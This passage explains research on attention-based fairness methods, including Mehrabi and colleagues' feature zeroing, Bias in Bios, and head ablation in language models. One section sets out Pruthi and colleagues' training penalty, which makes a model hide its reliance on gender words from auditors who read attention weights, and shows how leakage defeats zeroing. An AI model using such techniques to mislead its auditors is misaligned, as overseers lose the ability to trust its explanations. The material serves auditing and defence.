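A decay rate d of 0 removes the listed features, while 0.9 leaves them nearly intact. By lowering d in stages, a user can trace a curve of accuracy against SPD from one trained model. SPD does not depend on true outcomes, so the algorithm can run on people whose outcomes are not yet known, provided their group membership is known.

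The rule in step 3 uses only the sign of the difference, so a feature whose removal lowers SPD by 0.1 gets the same decay as one whose removal lowers it by 0.0001. The rule does not use accuracy. A difference of exactly zero also counts as unfair, so a column that never changes a decision is labelled unfair.

This last detail can help when two proxies are each sufficient for the model's decisions. Both differences are then zero, so the algorithm lists both proxies and removes them together. A rule that required a positive difference would keep both. The benefit is easily lost, though, because a feature stays off the list if removing it raises SPD even slightly.

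### The first synthetic test

Mehrabi and colleagues first tried the attributions on artificial data, where they knew how each feature related to the outcome. Write Ber(p) for a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and N(0, 1) for a standard normal variable. Their first scenario is:

- f₁ ~ Ber(0.9), the protected attribute
- f₂ ~ Ber(0.5)
- f₃ ~ N(0, 1)
- y ~ Ber(0.9) if f₂ = 1, and Ber(0.1) if f₂ = 0

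Only f₂ helps predict the outcome y. As expected, zeroing f₂ cut accuracy drastically, zeroing f₁ made the predictions fairer, and zeroing f₃ had almost no effect.

The protected attribute has no relation to the outcome here, so the model's unfairness arises by chance from limited data. Only a tenth of the people have f₁ = 0, so a few errors among them can produce a sizeable gap between the two groups. Even a model that ignored f₁ would have an average SPD of about 0.04 in samples of 1,000 people, because f₂ would differ between the groups by chance. SPD cannot be negative, so averaging over samples does not cancel out these chance gaps.

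In the 2021 preprint, but not the 2022 version, Mehrabi and colleagues reported that zeroing f₂ also increased the bias. They attributed this to the model then having to rely on f₁. By their sign rule, f₂ "helps mitigate unfairness", although it carries no information about the protected attribute. The trained model's parameters are fixed, so it cannot change what it relies on. Instead, a small contribution from f₁, which f₂ used to outweigh, now decides the outcome. If the decisions followed f₁ completely, SPD would be 1 and accuracy 0.5.

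### The second synthetic test, worked by hand

The second scenario contains a proxy:

- f₂ ~ Ber(0.5)
- f₁ ~ Ber(0.9) if f₂ = 1, and Ber(0.1) if f₂ = 0
- f₃ ~ N(0, 1)
- y ~ Ber(0.7) if f₂ = 1, and Ber(0.3) if f₂ = 0

The protected attribute is again f₁. It now agrees with f₂ for 90% of people but adds nothing to the prediction of y once we know f₂. Zeroing f₂ sharply reduced both bias and accuracy, while zeroing f₁ had little effect on either. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that removing the protected attribute alone does not make this model fair.

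An ideal model in this scenario would use f₂ itself as its prediction, which is right 70% of the time. Among people with f₁ = 1, 90% have f₂ = 1 and get a positive prediction, compared with 10% of those with f₁ = 0, so the SPD is 0.8. If the model uses nothing else, zeroing f₂ makes its prediction the same for everyone, so SPD falls to 0 and accuracy to 0.5.

The best prediction for a model trained without f₂ is f₁, since the probability of a positive outcome is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 among people with f₁ = 1 and, by symmetry, 0.34 among the others. This prediction has an accuracy of 0.66. Its SPD is 1 because everyone in one group gets a positive prediction and no one in the other does.

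| Predictor | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, predicting from f₂ | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Same model with f₁ zeroed | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Same model with f₂ zeroed | 0.50 | 0 |
| New model trained without f₁ | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| New model trained without f₂ | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| The true outcomes | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Zeroing f₂ removes the whole gap, while training without f₂ makes the gap as large as it can be. An organisation that stopped collecting f₂ because of the first result would end up with a less accurate model that sorts people entirely by the protected attribute. As in the earlier example of the sex and title columns, zeroing does not predict the effect of retraining. For f₁, the two methods happen to agree, so the conclusion about removing the protected attribute alone also holds for retraining.

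In the last row of the table, the true outcomes differ between the groups by only 32 percentage points. The model's predictions differ by 80 points because it predicts a yes for everyone whose chance is 70% and a no for everyone whose chance is 30%.

Even as a description of the trained model, the attribution can depend on details that don't affect the model's ordinary decisions. For example, suppose a model's score is the sum of +2 or −2 from feature f₂, +0.05 or −0.05 from f₁, and a constant c, and the decision is yes if the score is above zero. With c = 0.1 or c = 0, every decision follows f₂. If f₂'s contribution is removed, the scores with c = 0.1 are 0.15 and 0.05, so everyone gets a yes and SPD is 0. With c = 0, they are 0.05 and −0.05, so the decisions follow f₁ and SPD is 1. The attribution to f₂ is +0.8 in the first model and −0.2 in the second, although the two made identical decisions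 before the ablation. This probably explains why zeroing the predictive feature increased the bias in the first scenario and reduced it in the second. Reporting the change in probabilities alongside SPD would expose such cases, because the probabilities after the ablation would all be close to 50%.

### Proxies in real data

Mehrabi and colleagues then used two datasets common in fairness research. UCI Adult comes from a 1994 United States census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. Heritage Health contains physician records and insurance claims. The task is to predict the Charlson index, a measure of a patient's other illnesses used as an indicator of ten-year survival, and the protected attribute is age, in nine groups. Mehrabi and colleagues took the data preparation and splits from *Controllable Guarantees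 for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021), which used about 30,000 people for training and 15,000 for testing on Adult, and 40,000 and 11,000 on Health.

These are the three features whose removal improved each fairness measure most, in order:

| Dataset | SPD | Equality of opportunity and equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Relationship, marital status, sex | Sex, marital status, hours worked per week |
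| Health | Maximum and range of days since first service, length of stay unknown | Maximum and range of days since first service, months of drug counts |

On Adult, two proxies for sex, relationship and marital status, contributed more to the SPD than sex itself. This is easy to understand for relationship, which reveals the sex of many married people. Its six possible values include "Wife" and "Husband", according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Marital status has no such values, so it can contribute only if the model favors some marital statuses and men and women differ in how often they have them.

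On Adult, capital gains and losses improved both accuracy and fairness, so removing every column associated with money would have made this model worse on both counts. On Health, the average drug count and the maximum number of days since first service improved accuracy but reduced fairness, while the numbers of claims and specialities reduced both.

The accuracy findings for Health deserve little weight. In the published plot, the original model and all the single-feature ablations shown have accuracies between about 0.759 and 0.763. With 11,000 test patients, that range is a difference of about 44 correct predictions.

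### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The change in SPD after zeroing marital status is a causal effect on the model's decisions. The second synthetic scenario shows why the experiment cannot support the conclusion that marital status causes the income gap between men and women, or that sex affects income through marriage.

In the equations above, f₂ comes first and f₁ depends on it. We can reverse this order by letting f₁ be Ber(0.5) and f₂ be Ber(0.9) if f₁ = 1 and Ber(0.1) if f₁ = 0, with y still depending only on f₂. Every combination of f₁, f₂ and y has the same probability as before. Changing someone's f₁ would not affect their outcome in the original world, but in the reversed world, changing it from 0 to 1 would raise their chance of a positive outcome from 34% to 66%. The same training procedure would produce the same models in both worlds, and zeroing would give the same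 results, so we cannot use these results to determine which world we are in.

The way a dataset was collected can also hide causes. The Adult dataset includes only adults and older teenagers who had some income and worked at least some hours. If sex affects whether a person has paid work at all, that effect is missing from the data.

A feature can also contribute to the gap without the model discriminating. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) define direct discrimination as a direct causal effect of a protected attribute on decisions, and induced discrimination as a change in the causal influence of other features associated with that attribute. A model that predicts from f₂ alone in the second scenario does not discriminate directly, because changing f₁ does not change its decisions. There is also no sign of induced discrimination, since f₂ predicts the outcome equally well within each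 group, which gives the model good reason to use it regardless of its association with f₁. The SPD is still 0.8, and the method attributes all of it to f₂. Someone who cares about equal rates will regard this as the right answer, but checking whether the model treats similar people alike requires another test.

### Removing all the flagged features

In the paper's most severe setting, the decay rate is 0 and the model loses every listed feature. Mehrabi and colleagues compare the results with those of the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions separately for each group. The table gives accuracy first, then the fairness gap each method was meant to reduce. The last column describes a model that makes the most common prediction for everyone.

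| Dataset and measure | Zeroing flagged features | Hardt post-processing | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SPD | 0.77, 0.012 | 0.77, 0.013 | 0.75, 0 |
| Adult, equality of opportunity | 0.81, 0.020 | 0.83, 0.064 | 0.75, 0 |
| Adult, equalised odds | 0.81, 0.027 | 0.81, 0.047 | 0.75, 0 |
| Health, SPD | 0.68, 0.04 | 0.68, 0.05 | about 0.68, 0 |
| Health, equality of opportunity | 0.68, 0.15 | 0.75, 0.20 | about 0.68, 0 |
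| Health, equalised odds | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.69, 0.19 | about 0.68, 0 |

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that their method is comparable to post-processing and has identified the right features. The last column, which they do not report, casts doubt on this. A model that gives everyone the most common answer has no gap between groups on any of these measures, and its accuracy equals the share of people for whom that answer is correct.

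In the Adult dataset, 75.2% of people earn $50,000 or less once rows with missing values are removed, according to the University of Toronto's documentation. That leaves 30,162 training and 15,060 test rows, which matches the split used here. The fair model's accuracy of 0.77 is therefore less than two percentage points better than always predicting an income of $50,000 or less. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary logistic regression reaches 85% on this dataset, so the fair model achieves about a fifth of the gain that logistic regression does.

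This does not prove that the model predicts "no" for nearly everyone. Compared with predicting "no" for everyone, each "yes" adds one correct answer if the person earns over $50,000 and one error if they do not. The model could gain 1.8 points of accuracy by predicting "yes" for 1.8% of people and always being right, or for 18% and being right 55% of the time. The gap would be small in the first case mainly because almost nobody gets a "yes", and in the second because the model predicts "yes" for many people at similar rates in both groups. The rate of positive predictions in each group would distinguish the two cases, but accuracy and SPD cannot.

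For Health, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) reports a majority share of 68.0% and an accuracy of 75.1% for an ordinary model. *FARE* (2022) and *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) also report a majority share of 68%. These studies prepared the data differently, and *FARE* has over four times as many training rows, so the share in Mehrabi and colleagues' split may differ slightly. But Mehrabi and colleagues' original model scores about 0.76, close to Pouget and colleagues' ordinary model, and the Hardt method also ends at 0.68 when it targets SPD. Most likely, both methods have fallen to the accuracy of always predicting the majority class.

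If so, a constant prediction would be as accurate as the modified Health model and fairer by all three measures. The modified model still makes some distinctions between patients, since its gaps are not zero, but they don't improve its accuracy. The remaining SPD of 0.04 may not reflect age. If a classifier gave a positive prediction for a random half of 11,000 patients in nine equal age groups, the largest gap between groups would also average about 0.04.

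The results for Adult under equality of opportunity are much better evidence for the method. Its accuracy of 0.81 is well above that of the constant prediction, and the gap of 0.020 is less than a third of the Hardt method's 0.064, though accuracy is two points lower. Under equalised odds, the two methods have the same accuracy and zeroing leaves a smaller gap, but the standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.014 are large compared with the difference.

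Other researchers have guarded against models that collapse to a constant prediction. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* points out that a system that maps everyone to the same point would be 73.7% accurate on a dataset of law students. Gupta and colleagues score a method by its curve of accuracy against SPD, but first subtract the accuracy of the majority prediction, so a constant model gets no credit for its accuracy. Pouget and colleagues recommend using only tasks on which an ordinary model beats the majority prediction by more than five points. The Health dataset passes with a margin of about seven points, which still leaves little room to compare methods.

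Collapse to a constant prediction is easy to overlook in Adult because of the dataset's $50,000 income cutoff. Ding and colleagues found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994 and the 89th among women, so always predicting "no" is usually correct. They rebuilt the dataset with cutoffs from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three fairness methods, including the Hardt method. Equalising the groups reduced accuracy significantly more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. The median income was $26,000, so at the lower cutoff a constant prediction would be right only about half the time and would not look competitive.

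### Testing features singly and removing them together

The algorithm tests each feature with all the others present, then removes every listed feature at once. On Health, the original SPD lies between 0.51 and 0.56, and it stays within that range after each single removal in the published plot. Removing the whole list lowers SPD to 0.04 and accuracy by about eight points. The single removals gave almost no indication of either change. We would expect this if many columns carry similar information about a patient's age and health.

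Removing features jointly can also overcorrect. Suppose men have a 10-point advantage, to which features A and B contribute 8 points each, while the other features favor women by 6. Removing either A or B alone leaves a gap of 2 points, so the algorithm lists both. Removing both gives women a 6-point advantage, which is larger than the gap left by removing either one alone. If the effects scale with the weights, a decay rate of 0.375 for both features would close the gap. The best decay rate therefore need not be 0, even for a user who cares only about fairness.

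The Health results suggest that the feature lists may not be the best available. When Mehrabi and colleagues chose features by their effect on equalised odds, the final equalised odds difference was 0.10. By definition, the same model's equality of opportunity difference cannot be larger. When they chose features specifically to improve equality of opportunity, that difference was 0.15, at the same accuracy. The standard deviation is 0.085 in both cases, so the gap may be noise, but nothing in the algorithm prevents such a gap from occurring systematically.

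The algorithm, as written, also chooses the features using the test samples and then predicts for those same samples. A feature with no real effect on the gap will appear to increase it in some samples and reduce it in others, and the algorithm removes the feature only when removal happens to reduce the gap. The final SPD is therefore likely to be somewhat lower than it would be for new people. With 15,060 test rows and only 14 columns to choose from, this bias probably explains little of the fall on Adult, where the original SPD was at least 0.15, but it could easily be larger than the 0.001 by which zeroing beats the Hardt method. Choosing the features on one part of the data and measuring SPD on another would avoid the problem with almost no extra work.

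The gain in fairness is also specific to one classifier. Gupta and colleagues prove that limiting the information a vector contains about a protected attribute limits the SPD of any classifier that uses the vector. Zeroing attention weights does not guarantee such a limit, because the pooled vector r may still reveal a person's sex through columns the algorithm did not list, and new dense layers trained on r could raise the SPD again.

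### Later work on the same problem

Mehrabi and colleagues also compared their method with six that learn new representations of the data, and called theirs competitive. In the 2022 version, they acknowledge that their method does not achieve the best balance of accuracy and SPD on Adult. They suggest removing a feature only if it contributes little to accuracy, which would make collapse less likely. They also worry that someone could manipulate attention weights to produce a false explanation for unfair decisions.

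*Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) evaluates a newer method on the same two datasets, Adult and Health, with nearly the same splits. It uses the same measures, accuracy and the gap in positive predictions, so its results also need to be compared with those of a constant model.

Other researchers also adjust attention after training but do not choose input features to suppress. *Should We Attend More or Less?* changes how evenly language models spread their attention, and reports fairer text classification and generation with minimal loss of performance. In models that match images with text, *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) identifies attention heads that encode demographic information and either zeroes their output or replaces it with a demographic prototype. Because a head can carry information from many parts of an image, these interventions can reduce bias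 without showing which part of the input caused it.

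## Gender words in biographies: one success and one failure of zeroing

English biographies usually reveal a person's gender through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Ms". Researchers can list these words in advance, ablate the attention to them, and check the result by changing the words themselves. In one experiment, reducing the attention to gender words removed most of the gap between women and men in a classifier that separates nurses from dentists. In another, zeroing the attention to pronouns had almost no effect on a gender classifier, even though the pronouns alone determined the correct answer.

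### The biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the data has only two genders.

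They built three kinds of classifier: one that records which words occur, one that averages word vectors, and a recurrent network with an attention layer. For each occupation, they measured the true positive rate difference (TPRD), which is the rate for women minus the rate for men. The word-occurrence classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so an employer who used it to find surgeons would reach an even smaller share of women. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the TPRD was between 0.82 and 0.86, so the classifiers tended to recognise women less well relative to men in occupations with fewer women.

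De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and 11 gender words from the biographies and retrained. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74, partly because the remaining text still contains proxy features. New classifiers predicted gender from the scrubbed text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, on a sample where guessing would be right half the time.

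De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention weights to find the proxies. Their recurrent network gave more weight to the word "women" when trained on scrubbed biographies, and they concluded that it was using the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. This is plausible, but the network has a recurrent encoder before its attention layer, so the vector at "women" also carries content from surrounding words.

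They also showed the word "she" to a network trained on scrubbed text, and it gave the word much more attention than a network that had seen it throughout training. They attribute this to the word vectors, which were learned beforehand from a much larger collection of text and let a network respond to words missing from its own training data. Someone who deletes gender words before training therefore also needs to delete them when using the classifier.

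### Reducing attention to gender words after training

Mehrabi and colleagues applied the attention model from their income and health experiments to biographies of nurses and dentists from 2018. They trained it on the full text, then reduced the attention weights on gender words when testing it. They took these words from the list supplied with the dataset, so they did not have to find the unfair features by zeroing each word in turn. They write only that they "manipulated" the weights, so it is unclear whether they set them to zero or just lowered them.

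They compared this with an unmodified model and with a model trained on text in which they had masked the same kinds of words. Standard deviations are in brackets:

| Model | TPRD for nurses | TPRD for dentists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1905 (0.059) | 0.0474 (0.025) | 0.958 (0.011) |
| Gender words masked before training | 0.0616 (0.025) | 0.0380 (0.016) | 0.946 (0.011) |
| Attention to gender words reduced at test time | 0.0251 (0.020) | 0.0202 (0.010) | 0.951 (0.013) |

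The result for nurses is strong, because reducing attention removed about 87% of the gap, and the fall of 0.165 is almost three times the standard deviation of the original gap. The fall for dentists is only 0.027, about the size of the standard deviation, so it could be partly noise. The three accuracies are too close to rank.

A gap of this kind can close because the model recognises more male nurses or fewer female ones. Mehrabi and colleagues do not give the two rates separately, but the model probably recognised more male nurses, because accuracy fell so little. If nurses were half of the test set and 90% of them were women, lowering the women's rate by 16.5 points would reduce accuracy by about seven points, ten times the loss they observed.

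Reducing attention worked better than removing the words before training, possibly because a model trained on masked text has to find other ways to separate nurses from dentists, and words such as "husband" help if most of the nurses are women. A model trained on the full text can use "she", so it is less likely to learn these proxies, and it cannot learn them when its attention to "she" is cut after training. If this is right, it may be better to leave gender words in the training data and suppress them later, although most people would try removing them first. The two nurse gaps differ by 0.037, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.025, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

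Mehrabi and colleagues also show the three most heavily weighted words in some biographies. The unmodified model mostly gives its top weights to gender words, while the adjusted model gives them to words such as "R.N.", for registered nurse. This adds little to the evidence, because lowering the weights on gender words moves other words up the ranking whether or not the model's decision depends on them. The change in TPRD is much better evidence, because nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

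### Training a model to hide its use of gender

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could train a model that uses gender words while appearing to ignore them. Let m be a list with a 1 for each gender word in a text and a 0 for every other word, and let α be the list of attention weights. The sum αᵀm is then the total attention on gender words, which they call the attention mass. They added this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

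R = −λ·log(1 − αᵀm)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an attention mass of 50% and only 0.01 for a mass of 1%, and it grows without limit as the mass approaches 100%. The formula penalizes only large weights at the positions of gender words, not the use of gender itself.

One of their tasks was to separate surgeons from other physicians in the Bias in Bios data. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and Pruthi and colleagues made gender more informative still by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They tested a model with attention directly over word embeddings, a model with a recurrent encoder (a bidirectional LSTM), and BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. For BERT, they penalised either the average attention mass across heads or the highest mass in any head, in case an auditor inspected the heads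 one by one. All figures are percentages, and the penalised models have λ = 1:

| Model | Accuracy when trained without gender words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention mass, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention mass with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent encoder | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| BERT, average of heads | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | under 0.001 |
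| BERT, highest head | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | under 0.001 |

Gender words make up 6.5% of the text but received about half of the attention in the two simpler models after ordinary training. The penalty removed nearly all of that attention and reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The penalised models must still be using gender words, because models trained without those words are two to three points less accurate.

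The penalty doesn't always work so well. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and the embedding model's fell to chance. Only BERT kept its accuracy, at about 90%. The researchers suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to classify accurately while keeping attention off the review. The models had to use nearly half the words in the text while giving them little attention, which is harder than doing so for a few pronouns.

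They then tested whether people would be misled. Three graduate students looked at predictions from recurrent models, with words highlighted according to their attention weights, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They saw 50 examples for each of three models:

| Attention | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlighting, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
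| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Penalised for attention to gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ from the ordinary attention, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's study | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models had an accuracy of about 96%. Wiegreffe and Pinter's method tended to put all the attention on one uninformative word, and the students distrusted it. The gender penalty left high weights on relevant words such as "medicine", which made its highlighting more believable.

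The study had only three participants, so it gives little evidence of how often professional auditors would be fooled. Individual predictions also had no correct answer, because a model can use gender without needing it for a particular surgeon. But the participants clearly judged the influence of gender by whether the gender words were highlighted, which a developer can control.

### How the models kept using the words

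The obvious next step for a suspicious auditor is to zero the weights instead of reading them. Pruthi and colleagues tried this on a separate task. They took biographies from Wikipedia and labelled each one female or male purely from its pronouns, discarding any that had no gendered pronouns or had both kinds. They trained models with the penalty on attention to pronouns, then set the pronoun weights to zero. Again, the figures are percentages, and the ranges cover two strengths of the penalty:

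| Model | Accuracy when trained without pronouns | Accuracy with penalty | Attention mass with penalty | Accuracy after zeroing pronoun weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 66.8 | 99.2–99.4 | 0.8–3.4 | about 50 |
| Recurrent encoder | 63.3 | 100 | under 0.000001 | over 99 |

Zeroing the attention weights on pronouns cut the embedding model's accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for two equally common classes, showing that it relied on them. The recurrent model's accuracy stayed above 99%, even though it also relied on the pronouns. We can be confident of this because a recurrent model trained without pronouns was right only 63.3% of the time, so the other words could not have supported such high accuracy.

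Through contextualisation, the recurrent model's encoder copied the information in the pronouns into the vectors for neighbouring words, and the attention layer put its weight on those vectors. The penalty and the zeroing both operate on positions in the text, so neither affects a copy stored at another position. The pronoun weights were already so small that zeroing them could hardly have changed anything.

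Pruthi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models that produce a sequence of words. In one task, the model had to swap each pair of neighbouring words, and they penalised attention to the input word it needed at each step. Attention to those words fell from 94.5% to 0.03%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Some of the penalised models moved their attention one or two positions away from the needed word, and others moved it all to the first position. These models differed only in their random starting values, so an auditor could not know in advance where to look.

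The embedding model has no encoder to do this. Instead, the vectors for pronouns became much longer during training, which made up for their smaller weights.

This is possible even though the same embedding also determines the weight, because only the part of the embedding that points along the query affects the weight. The rest can grow without changing it. Suppose a text has one pronoun and nine other words, and each embedding consists of two numbers. The attention layer uses the first number as the score, and the classifier uses only the second. The other nine words have the embedding (0, 0).

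| Pronoun embedding | Pronoun's attention weight | Pooled second number | After zeroing the pronoun's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 1.1), ordinary training | 50% | 0.55 | 0 |
| (−2.3, 50), penalised training | 1.1% | 0.55 | 0 |

The two models would look completely different in an attention heatmap, but the classifier receives the same evidence in both, and zeroing the weights removes all of it. Longer vectors therefore mislead an auditor who reads the weights but not one who zeroes them, while contextualisation misleads both.

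Zeroing gave a different result from retraining, as it did with the synthetic tables. Embedding models trained without pronouns reached 66.8% by using other words, while the zeroed model did no better than chance.

BERT is a less clear case. In every layer of BERT, Pruthi and colleagues blocked information from passing between gender words and other words, so ordinary leakage cannot explain how the model kept its accuracy. Longer vectors might explain it, but Pruthi and colleagues demonstrate that growth only in the embedding model.

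### Why zeroing worked for nurses and failed for pronouns

The two experiments are consistent if the nurse and dentist classifier has no encoder, which is how Mehrabi and colleagues describe it. They apply attention directly to the embedding of each feature in their equations, and they say the same model handles both tables and text. Such a model has no leakage, so zeroing the weight on "she" removes all of the word's content.

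Some doubt remains, because they cite a text classifier with a recurrent encoder as their inspiration, and their code may have kept that encoder. If it did, the fall in TPRD would still be a real effect of reducing those weights, but it would be harder to attribute to the gender words alone, since the vectors at their positions would also contain content from nearby words. Some of the influence of gender might also remain in the nearby words' vectors.

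Another difference that could matter is that Pruthi and colleagues used a penalty to train their models to conceal something, and Mehrabi and colleagues did not. But zeroing worked on the embedding model, which had the same penalty, so the encoder made the difference and the penalty alone cannot explain why zeroing failed.

The penalty probably made the leakage more extreme. After ordinary training, the recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns, and zeroing might have badly damaged that model's performance. Pruthi and colleagues report the zeroing test only for penalised models, so their result shows how much information an encoder can move when training rewards it, but not how much it usually moves. Serrano and Smith tested ordinary recurrent classifiers, whose decisions often didn't change until the attention weights on a large share of the words were zeroed. This suggests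 that leakage is common even without a penalty.

### What an auditor can conclude from no change

If an auditor zeroes the attention weights on every gender word in a hiring model and no decision changes, what this shows depends on whether the model has an encoder. Without one, the result is good evidence that those decisions do not need the gender words. With one, it shows only that the decisions do not need the vectors at those positions. The model may ignore gender, or it may get it from the neighbouring vectors. A dishonest developer could produce this result by adding one term to the training loss.

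A positive result is more informative than a null result, which can occur because leakage hides an effect of gender words. If decisions change after zeroing, the model was using something at those positions.

To settle a null result, the auditor should change the gender words in the input, before the encoder processes them. Deleting these words is simple but leaves broken sentences that may be unlike anything in the training data. Swapping "she" for "he" keeps the text natural. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their classifiers this way, removing first names and swapping the other gender words. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-occurrence classifier, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent attention network. Even the lowest figure is about 4,600 of the 99,335 test biographies. Removing the names may have caused some of these changes,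 so a cleaner test would replace each name with one typical of the other gender.

Swapping pronouns can change a prediction that zeroing them does not, even if no information has leaked. Suppose a model predicts "surgeon" whenever its score is above zero. In a man's biography, the medical terms add 0.3 to the score and the male pronouns add 0.5, while female pronouns would subtract 0.5. Zeroing the pronouns lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, so the prediction stays the same. Swapping them lowers it to −0.2, so the prediction changes. The swap has a larger effect because it adds evidence against "surgeon".

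Combining the two interventions would separate these cases. The auditor runs the model on the original biography and the swapped one, each time zeroing the weights on the gender words and renormalising the rest. If each gender word has a one-word replacement, the two texts differ only at the zeroed positions, so a model with no encoder must give exactly the same probabilities for both. Any difference must come from information that the encoder copied elsewhere, and its size measures the leakage. Renormalising is necessary because the other weights would otherwise still depend on the removed words' scores.

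Swapping the gender words is enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether they affect decisions. The swap works however the model routes the information, so the penalty used by Pruthi and colleagues can't hide the effect from this test. The auditor should record changes in probability as well as decision flips.

Even if swapping has no effect, the model may still treat women and men differently because of other words, such as "husband" or the name of a women's college. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that their swap shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, since that person might have had a different career and written a different biography.

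## Removing attention heads to find and reduce bias in language models

Swapping the gender words in a biography shows whether a classifier uses them, but not which parts of the model turn them into a biased prediction. Researchers often search for those parts in transformers by removing whole attention heads and measuring bias again.

A head's attention weights form a grid, with a row for each attending position and a column for each position it can attend to. Zeroing the weights on one feature clears one column, usually in many heads, while ablating a head clears that head's whole grid, so the head contributes nothing anywhere in the text.

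Removing a head therefore tests a component of the model, not a part of the input. If removing it narrows the gap between women and men, the head may have been passing on pronouns, occupations, or grammatical information that later layers need to use the pronouns or occupations. To attribute the effect to gender words, researchers also need to change those words and measure how much of the resulting difference depends on the head.

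### Following a pronoun through GPT-2

Vig and colleagues included this step in their 2020 study of gender bias. For their experiments on heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which makes her the farmer. Their bias measure y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", so a low y means the model follows the stereotype.

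They then changed "she" to "he" and measured the total, direct and indirect effects on y in the same way as for "The nurse said that". The indirect effect is the part of the pronoun's influence that comes from changing which words a head attends to. Vig and colleagues took all the weights from real sentences rather than setting any to zero, so the model is less likely to be in an off-distribution state than after an ablation.

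In the smallest standard GPT-2, the swap raised y by 25% on average, compared with 7% in an untrained copy. The 25% is somewhat inflated because it excludes sentences with negative effects and those with the smallest positive effects. Over all 160 sentences, the increase was 11.5%.

Ten of the 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. Many of the other 134 had effects in the opposite direction. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, so the contributions of those 134 must mostly cancel out. In the same model, but on another set of sentences, the neurons' separate effects summed to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3, so testing neurons one at a time would miss almost all of their joint effect.

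The other models that predict the next word also showed this concentration in a few heads. In BERT, it depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Sharper and flatter attention

*Should We Attend More or Less?*, a 2023 study by Zayed and colleagues, multiplies the attention scores in every head by a number β before the softmax. A β below 1 spreads attention more evenly, and a β above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring words.

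An earlier proposal was to spread attention during training, so that a model would rely less on a few stereotyped words. Zayed and colleagues found that this is not always the right direction. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect sexist tweets and toxic comments, and chose the β that most improved fairness while costing less than 3% in performance:

| Dataset | Best β for BERT | Best β for RoBERTa |
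|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.5 | 4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.3 | 9 |
| Jigsaw | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two models needed opposite changes on the first two datasets. Zayed and colleagues suggest that spreading attention helps when the most heavily weighted words are stereotyped, and hurts when it shifts weight onto such words. This is plausible, but β alters every attention weight, so the experiment can't show which words were responsible.

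The gains were modest, between 0.6% and 2.7%. Their fairness measure compares predictions before and after flipping the gender words in a sentence, so a model that ignores its input gets a perfect score. As β approached zero, fairness rose and performance fell. The 3% limit guards against this only imperfectly, because they measure performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not change if every score kept its rank but fell below the threshold for "toxic" and the model stopped flagging anything.

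### Zeroing heads that contribute to unfair answers

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) zero selected attention heads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. Their 2,516 questions require a model to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. They asked each question in two ways, once telling the model to answer directly and once telling it to think step by step. All eight models gave fewer unfair answers when thinking step by step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 22.1%.

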